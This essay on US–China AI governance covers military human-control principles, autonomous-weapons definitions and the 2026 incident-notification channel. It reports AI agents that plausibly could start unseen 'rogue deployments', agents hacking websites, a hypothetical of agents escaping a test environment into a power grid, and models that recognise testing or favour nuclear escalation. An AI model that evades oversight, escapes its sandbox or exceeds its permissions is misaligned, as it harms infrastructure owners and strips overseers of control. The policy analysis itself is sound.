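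In the state newspaper Global Times (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*), Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, reasonably defends the Chinese approach on the grounds that outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more freely than a closed one. Anthropic could examine GLM-5.3's weights without asking Z.ai, but Z.ai could not do the same with Mythos 5. Open weights therefore make up for some of what Chinese developers leave out of their reports, but only after release, when the model is already publicly available.

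They don't help with models that a company uses internally and has not released. Some Western laboratories have allowed more scrutiny of these models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing. The four companies let METR publish this conclusion, although it was embarrassing and concerned a danger that users would never have seen. METR's study did not include any Chinese developer. Concordia AI published its assessment when V4 Pro was already on the market.

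## Do the two sides agree on human control of military AI?

The laws on chatbots and frontier models do not apply to the armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and China's rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public. For military AI, governments have mostly published principles, and almost every set includes human control in some form. The principles differ on what a person must control and when.

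Much of the argument concerns autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A person still switches the weapon on, but the software then determines what it hits. People disagree about whether armies already use such weapons. Experts told the news agency DPA that there was no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Activists believe that some armed drones in conflict zones already strike targets independently.

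### Why mistakes are harder to undo

A missile strike cannot be undone, whereas a bank can reverse its model's mistaken refusal of a loan if the applicant complains.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls autonomous weapons "unpredictable" because, unlike a bullet, they have no fixed path once fired, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The person who launches one may not know what it will hit, or where. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that these systems don't understand context as people do, and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". A system trained to recognise armed men might attack a farmer carrying a long tool. Poor robustness is also more dangerous in war than in a bank, because the enemy is trying to fool the sensors.

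Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. If one officer had to check 1,000 recommended targets in 24 hours, each would get less than 90 seconds. Twenty officers working around the clock could spend almost half an hour on each, enough to compare a satellite image with a map but not to find out why a neural network chose the building. Planners can examine targets chosen weeks in advance more carefully, so they have the least time when AI finds targets during the fighting. An officer who has seen the system get hundreds of targets right may also stop looking closely.

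AI can contribute to a disaster without controlling any weapon. An essay in the American security policy magazine War on the Rocks (2026) cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. Analysts can usually expose a false report if they have time to find a second source, but faster AI advice on both sides leaves them less time to do so.

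### China's papers of 2021 and 2025

In December 2021, China presented a position paper on military AI to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, asked "great powers" in particular to show restraint, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. In the paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls humans "the final subject of responsibility" and insists that weapon systems remain under human control. It also asks for efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time" and for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life.

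The ministry repeated the points about responsibility and control in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which it sent to the UN that April. It was more specific about testing than before, proposing a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Software that schedules truck repairs would presumably need less testing than software that picks targets. But the ministry did not define the levels or say who would run the tests, and it left each country to write its own rules.

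The 2025 text omits the earlier wording on suspension at any time. This omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the text is shorter and refers readers to the 2021 paper.

Neither text mentions explainability or transparency. The ministry knew both terms, since it used them in its 2022 ethics paper for the same convention. When it writes about weapons, it asks for AI that is reliable and "controllable" or "manageable". A commander could stop such a weapon without knowing why it had chosen its target. The ministry may have omitted the two terms because a call for transparency about weapons would invite other governments to ask what China discloses about its own.

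Both papers ask countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage". American policy contradicts this. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The Chinese principle also suits a country that thinks it is behind. War on the Rocks notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Because the principle only covers "absolute" advantage, it leaves room to pursue a large one.

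### Western rules, and which still apply

The Pentagon has published far more detailed rules for its own forces than China has. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. The Pentagon must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or get its operator's input before continuing. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them.

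Some systems are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised defences that fire at incoming missiles or other objects when an attack comes too fast for people to respond to each one. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities at all, so it wouldn't apply to an AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid.

Unlike the Chinese papers, the directive explicitly requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The explanation is for the military's own staff, not the public, the enemy or the people under attack. "Appropriate" human judgment does not mean that a person must approve each strike. The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban any category of them.

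The directive's future is uncertain. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, but that deadline passed in September and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has issued one. The memorandum uses neither "explainable" nor "transparent". Trump wants AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", wording that closely resembles Chinese policy texts. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. This requirement is close to the supply-chain meaning of the Chinese word for "controllable".

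The Pentagon had already revised its targeting instructions in April, without publishing them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new text anticipates a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If officers only monitor, they can no longer stop a strike by withholding approval and have to notice a mistake and intervene in time. The text adds that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

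*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to reach initial operational capability by October 2027. The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly. This will make it harder to give each drone an attentive operator, but it doesn't break any principle of human control, since people can fly drones remotely.

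In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 50 states, but not China, later endorsed. It asks each state to make its military AI transparent to its own defence personnel and to be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, and Trump's memorandum does not mention it, so its current influence on US policy is doubtful.

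NATO's AI principles date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024. They require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website that treats them as current. They also include explainability and traceability. Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", though its defence ministry elsewhere describes its position as "meaningful human control".

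| Text | Human control | Explainability or transparency | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 paper | Weapons under human control; suspension at any time | Neither | Diplomatic position, cited again in 2025 |
| China's 2025 submission | Humans finally responsible; weapons under human control | Neither | Diplomatic position |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Both, for the military's own personnel | Internal US rule; update ordered in June 2026 |
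| US memorandum of June 2026 | "Controllable" AI and a clear chain of command | Neither | In force |
| US-led political declaration | Human responsibility; ability to switch systems off | Transparency to a state's own personnel | Never binding; current US support unclear |
| NATO principles | Judgment, care and clear human responsibility | Both | Current, but not a treaty |

Even within the United States, the government and an AI company disagree about how much autonomy is acceptable. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. Hegseth then sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Anthropic's objection was partly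 about technical uncertainty, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough.

### Which weapons would China ban?

China divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which it would regulate. In a 2022 working paper for the convention's expert group, it gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

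- The weapon is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five. Suppose an army sends a drone to search an area for armoured vehicles, and it finds one and attacks without human approval. An operator could have sent an abort command, the drone attacks only what it classifies as an armoured vehicle, and its software doesn't change in flight.

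This drone is autonomous by Human Rights Watch's definition, because sensors and software chose the target. It has only the first two of China's five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon, so China could sign a ban on such weapons and still keep the drone. Even if the drone often mistook buses for armoured vehicles, it would fall outside China's definition, because it would be misidentifying targets rather than attacking regardless of target.

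If the enemy jams the radio link, the abort command can't reach the drone, so nobody can stop it, even though its designers meant it to be stoppable. China's wording leaves open whether such a drone would then be unacceptable. Jamming is routine in modern war, so a treaty would have to settle that question.

Few commanders would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it might kill their own troops, so China would give up very little under a ban that used this definition. However, China also proposed that acceptable weapons must stay under human control, allow people to suspend them at any time and comply with humanitarian law. If other states accepted strict versions of these conditions, the ban's narrowness would matter less.

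The fifth characteristic is the clearest sign in China's military texts of concern about technical uncertainty, since it describes a machine that develops in ways its makers did not foresee. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. But it would ban a weapon for being unpredictable alone, whereas China would apparently ban only a weapon that had the other four characteristics as well.

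### The nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru in November 2024. This is the most specific agreement on military AI between the two countries. It appeared in the governments' accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty.

The commitment covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. An AI early-warning system could misread satellite data and report 20 incoming missiles with high confidence. With only a few minutes to decide, the president might believe the report and order a launch. The United States would have kept its commitment because a human made the decision, yet a machine's error would have started the war. War on the Rocks warns about hallucinated intelligence of this kind, and about AI advisers that bias leaders towards escalation. Guarding against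 such errors would require further commitments, such as having officers confirm any warning through a separate system that doesn't use AI.

Both leaders had good reason to mean what they said, because neither would want a machine to take this decision from him. For the same reason, the statement probably changed little. But it did show that the two governments could agree that one use of AI is unacceptable. They haven't reached a similar agreement on AI in conventional weapons.

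Trump's June memorandum has since rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. It went further than the statement with Xi because it covered the information a president receives. The published text of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although its classified annex or other policies may contain a similar ban.

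In its account of the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This statement covers all AI, so it is broader than the 2024 statement, but it is vaguer about what either country must do.

### Summits and votes

China and the United States both endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the second, held in Seoul in 2024. According to the Singaporean research school RSIS (2026), neither country endorsed the document from the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

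The A Coruña text makes modest demands. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the summit. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 and includes Britain, France and Germany. Washington and Beijing both stayed out while most of Europe signed, so the main division on this text was not between China and the West.

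China's representative promised to strengthen exchanges and "practical cooperation" with all countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A *Beijing Daily* reporter said the United States refused to sign for strategic reasons. China, which is also developing military AI, has its own strategic reasons not to sign.

The United States and China have voted differently at the UN. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The United States voted against it, together with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, while China was one of nine states that abstained. In 2023, the United States voted for a milder resolution asking the UN secretary-general for a report and China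 abstained, so the American position has moved more than the Chinese one.

A month later, the convention's 128 members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. China expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to Antena 3. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed to spend five years on them. Its delegates told the meeting that Trump and Xi had that week discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. Reports of the European positions conflict. Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the countries that resisted binding rules, while IBTimes UK cites NPR as placing them among those calling for a strict timetable to negotiate such rules.

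China can be open to a protocol and still have abstained, because a protocol's value depends on which weapons it covers. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China can appear more cooperative than the United States while keeping nearly every weapon it might want.

The meeting did not resolve that ambiguity. After Russia obstructed the talks from the first day, members agreed to develop an instrument within two years. Experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts have to work by consensus, so China, the United States or Russia could block a definition it disliked.

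### Principles that nobody can inspect

Neither China nor the United States lets the other examine its military AI. War on the Rocks points out that the understandings the two governments reached in 2026, including a channel for reporting incidents, have no means of verification or enforcement.

Inspection would be difficult even between governments that trusted each other more. Inspectors can count missiles, but human control of a drone may depend on a few lines of software. An army could show inspectors software that waits for an operator's approval, then install a different version the next day. Even with the neural network's weights, inspectors could not reliably predict how it would behave in a new situation.

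Armies also have sound reasons for secrecy. An enemy who saw a weapon's test results would learn which disguises fool its sensors. An explanation that helps American or Chinese officers decide whether to trust a system's recommendation could also help the other side's engineers defeat the system. A government can therefore sincerely want explainable weapons but refuse to explain them to anyone outside its own forces.

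But some of the secrecy goes further than this requires. The Pentagon used to publish its instructions on choosing targets, sometimes after freedom of information requests. The latest public version is from 2018, although the current one is not classified. American law still gives Congress some access. One provision, as summarised by AGORA, requires the Pentagon to tell congressional defence committees within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09, and to explain why. The Chinese military has published no comparable directive, so outsiders don't know what rules it could waive.

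Each side therefore judges the other mainly by its reputation and its purchases. In the June memorandum, Trump accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without giving examples. A Chinese planner could draw a similar conclusion from the new Autonomous Warfare Command. If each side assumes the other will give up human control to gain speed, each has a reason to do so first, even if both would prefer to keep it.

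## What have China and Western governments agreed on AI safety?

On civilian AI, China and Western governments have mostly agreed to keep talking. They have made one joint declaration on frontier risks and held a few rounds of talks between officials. Since September 2026, the US and China have also had a plan for a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Beijing

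In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, agreed that frontier models could do catastrophic harm, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes them hard to predict. They also called for more transparency from the companies that develop such models. Because the uncertainty here is technical and the transparency means disclosure by developers, China endorsed both concerns in the sense that Western safety researchers give them. Each government remained free to decide what to do about them.

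American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese team included officials from the CAC and the industry ministry, and the American team came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), relaying the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account. Each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. China also argued for the UN as the main forum and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The ministry's account mentions no joint measures. The two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons followed six months later, but by May 2025 Concordia AI thought the official talks might have stalled.

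Britain began its own dialogue with China that month. Sun Xiaobo, who would later give the Xi'an speech on "secure and controllable" AI, led the Chinese delegation in Beijing, which again included the CAC. According to the Chinese summary, both sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI and help for developing countries. Britain had not published a summary when Concordia AI wrote about the meeting. Frontier risks may have come up, since the British government often raises them, but the Chinese summary doesn't mention them.

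By then China also had an organisation for such conversations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris, and presented it as its version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

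With a coalition, the government doesn't have to choose one body to lead on frontier safety, and China can discuss the subject outside the UN, its usual preferred forum. But CnAISDA's exact relationship to the state is unclear. CnAISDA does not test models itself, so Britain or the United States would have to approach CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory to compare test methods.

### From Beijing to Washington

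Trump and Xi agreed to start talking about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments described the purpose differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned about proliferation, not loss of control. He told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol", in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue on 19 May and spoke of AI serving "the progress of human civilisation".

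China listed the dialogue among the summit's results but gave no date for it. The United States had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* a week later.

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos probably helped to bring the two sides together. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for keeping China out. They then worried that American companies could build such systems, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. On this account, China wanted crisis communication because it feared foreign models rather than its own, but that still gives it a reason to want the channel to work.

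The dialogue took shape in September as part of the trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent and Vice Premier He lead the dialogue and have already held a first session, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Calling that session the first leaves out the Geneva talks, which China's Foreign Ministry had also called a first meeting.

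The choice of He and Bessent has advantages, since both have direct access to their presidents and their teams meet often. But the CAC's officials, who took part in the Geneva talks, know far more about Chinese models than trade negotiators do, and neither government has published a list of who took part this time. The talks also depend on the trade calendar, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them.

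### The September summaries, line by line

After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published a list of results. AI is seventh on China's list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China also published an account of the presidents' conversation.

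| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "AI" throughout | "Super Intelligence (SI)", which the leaders agreed to use |
| Dialogue | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | The same, with "SI" |
| Next exchange | "In November 2026" | "By November 2026" |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | The same, with "SI" |
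| Preventing misuse | In the account of the conversation, not in the list | Not in the passage on AI |
| Human control | In the account of the conversation, not in the list | Not in the passage on AI |

The lists match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The rest of the texts also suggests this. In May, the White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), based the whole relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments were using the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

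Human control of AI is a Chinese position that the United States did not contradict, but the two countries have not yet agreed on it. War on the Rocks correctly finds the sentence about it on the Chinese side only. That sentence comes from the account of what Xi told Trump, and China did not include it among its own eight results. Xi certainly wanted it on the record, since he also said at the White House that AI's development should be "always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

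Trump was more relaxed about AI at that point. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi's call for the two countries to "manage AI for good" is hard to reconcile with Trump's account of China's position.

The American fact sheet uses the term "super intelligence", which China has not confirmed. When asked about it, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and China continued to write "AI". Safety researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition no accident so far would count as an "SI incident". However, the Trump administration uses the term for all AI, so the difference shouldn't matter in practice unless one of the governments wants an excuse not to use the hotline.

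Neither government's passage contains the words "uncertainty", "explainability" or "transparency". Bessent, however, described the notification system as a way of getting "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

### Bessent's speech

In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi made a broader request, asking that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). The Trump administration opposes global rules of this kind.

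On 10 November, Bessent offered a narrower programme in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

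The testing proposal is the most promising one in the 2026 talks for bringing the two safety agendas together. Developers in both countries already use some of the same tests for cyberattacks, so officials would have something specific to compare. They might start with how testers draw out a model's best performance, or how they detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The governments could exchange methods without handing over models or test results.

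Even so, a government might not want to share some testing methods with a rival. For example, a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains expert knowledge of the steps that novices get wrong. Bessent also described only what the American side expected, and China's published summaries of September and November do not mention testing.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds that China said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI.

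The American account came in interviews and a press conference. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on a limit to military AI, which was one of the trip's main achievements. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
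- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These versions would permit different things. Suppose an armed drone finds and destroys a truck without anyone approving the strike. Under the first version, a human should have been involved. Under the other two, the strike might be too small to be covered, or a general's order for the wider operation might count as enough human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do.

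In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. VOA also notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding. China's written account covers human control of all AI, while Bessent spoke of human involvement in military action, though both could be accurate reports of the same conversation.

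At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

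No written American summary of the Shenzhen meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Bloomberg noted its absence just after the talks. This matters because written summaries from both sides would show whether "joint guardrails", the military understanding and Xi's sentence on human control were three agreements, one agreement or none.

It is also doubtful whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. China's commerce ministry expected the next session of the dialogue before the end of the month, but neither government appears to have reported one. The Korea Times assumed in September that the "next exchange" would be the presidents' meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange, but it also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan, and there is no public sign that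 anyone compared methods for testing models.

### Openness between rivals

War on the Rocks argues that the American and Chinese plans are best understood as confidence-building measures. Rivals take these voluntary steps to share more information and communicate in a crisis, so that they avoid a war neither wants. Unlike arms control, they don't limit what either side may build.

The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1972 the two navies agreed on ways to reduce the danger of incidents at sea, and in 1987 the governments agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risks. They extended the centres' work to computer-related crises in 2013. In 2016 President Obama used the line to warn President Putin about election interference.

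The record with China is less encouraging. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, cite this episode and find it unclear how the new system would do better. A working connection doesn't help if officials have orders not to answer until their leaders agree on a position. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

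States can use a hotline to tell each other about events and intentions, such as that a test went wrong, that the agents belong to a company, or that nobody ordered an attack. This is quite different from what safety researchers want to know about a model. An official can report all of it truthfully even if nobody understands why the agents acted as they did. And if a laboratory published every weight and test result for a model, Beijing might still not know whether the American government was behind an intrusion.

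The two kinds of transparency are connected in an emergency. When a government says that an intrusion was an accident, its evidence will mostly be logs and the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning is unreliable, as some experiments at Google and elsewhere suggest it can be, the government has less evidence to offer. Better interpretability would therefore make hotlines more useful.

### American agents in a Chinese power grid

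*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that around 700 agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche asks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* what would happen if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

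Suppose an American laboratory is testing a new model's hacking skills. The AI agents being tested escape the test environment and get into the network of a power company in Guangdong. At two in the morning, early afternoon in Washington, the Chinese engineers notice that somebody has taken over administrator accounts in the system that controls 40 substations, though the power is still on.

The first problem is who would know about an incident. The laboratory holds the logs and can probably stop the agents, but, going by past cases, it may not notice for days or even months. Even if it notices, it still needs someone to tell. California's law may allow it 15 days to report the incident, and no law requires it to call the Treasury. Lim and Kok find that the plans for the channel leave out private companies altogether.

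It is also unclear who would answer a call. Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent lead the dialogue, but they can't staff a line around the clock. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds nothing in the public statements about who would do so or what should happen after an alert. An American call might go to the CAC, the security ministry or the commerce ministry. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so a Chinese general might call the Pentagon while a trade official calls the Treasury.

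Suppose the right people do get through. To be of any use, the American official would have to disclose at least these facts:

- which company's agents they are, and that no government agency is directing them
- when they escaped and which Chinese systems they have reached
- which accounts and addresses they use, so that engineers can block them
- whether the company has stopped them, and whether any copies are still running

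No published text requires any of this, and each side would have reasons to withhold information. From the full logs, China would learn how good an unreleased American model is at hacking and get a working method for breaking into similar systems. China would have to confirm which of its substations were vulnerable.

Beijing then has to decide whether to believe that it was an accident, since a real attacker would also say so. The United States accuses Chinese state hackers of planting themselves in American infrastructure, and when reporters asked Trump about cyberattacks in May, he replied, "what they do, we do too". Stopping the agents at an agreed minute would prove that the Americans control them now, but a deliberate attacker could do the same.

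A warning would be far more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, since an attacker has little reason to reveal a successful intrusion. The channel is therefore most valuable when companies detect escapes quickly and tell their government at once, but companies can't currently be relied on to do either. An American official might also hesitate to send a warning because China's security ministry used the Hugging Face intrusion to warn publicly about American AI, and could do the same with a confidential alert.

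Even a timely and honest call would not settle what China does next, because neither government has promised to delay retaliation while the other investigates, to send technical staff, or to make the company pay for the damage.

### Incidents without a definition

Anyone would call the power grid case an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP, asks whether the term would also cover a stolen model or a market crash. China's guide to AI emergencies suggests it could include forbidden political content, which American officials would usually regard as free speech.

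Under Bessent's plan, as paraphrased by EconoTimes, each side would warn the other about serious incidents involving "its" models. It is hard to say which side an open-weight model belongs to. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and attacked an American hospital with it, the Chinese developer might learn of the attack from the news, and Beijing could reasonably say that it had nothing to report. Yet Bessent's stated reason for starting the dialogue in May was to keep powerful models away from such people.

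Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a working system would need designated contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Sun thinks it could be the first mechanism between the two countries made specifically for AI crises, and that they don't have to trust each other to use it, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. This is a good reply to those who dismiss the channel because the two governments are rivals, since the 1963 hotline connected the United States and the Soviet Union, which were worse enemies.

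Verification is harder to provide. If China reports nothing for a year, American officials cannot tell whether nothing happened, the companies failed to notice, or Beijing kept quiet. China would have the same doubt about American silence. Independent reports, such as those from security firms, would sometimes reveal an unreported incident. Inspectors inside the laboratories would catch more, but nobody has proposed giving a rival government such access.

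There is also no penalty for silence. In 2023, Russia showed how easily a country can leave such arrangements when it announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks notes that a break with established practice can itself be an early warning, but the AI channel does not yet have an established practice.

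A treaty that fills all these gaps is not close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, told AFP that an arms control agreement for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Naming the people at each end of the line would be much easier. The presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

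## Where do their interests still conflict?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents, but they compete over almost everything else in AI. They disagree about whether to publish model weights, how fast to develop AI, who should write international rules, and who may have access to chips and models. A dispute blocks safety cooperation if one side refuses to work with the other until they settle it, but only limits cooperation if they can set it aside and work on something else.

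### What open weights reveal

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its weights and enough of its design to run it. They can query it without the developer watching, retrain it, and attach probes to its activations, which an ordinary customer of a closed model can't do. But an open-weight model isn't necessarily open source. Chinese developers usually withhold their training data, the software that prepared it and the training code, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. The weights also don't show which safety tests the developer ran.

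Open weights are one kind of transparency because they make the finished model available to everyone, but seeing all 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 wouldn't tell an applicant why the model had refused them a loan. The training data might show that the model had learned from prejudiced lending decisions, but developers rarely publish it.

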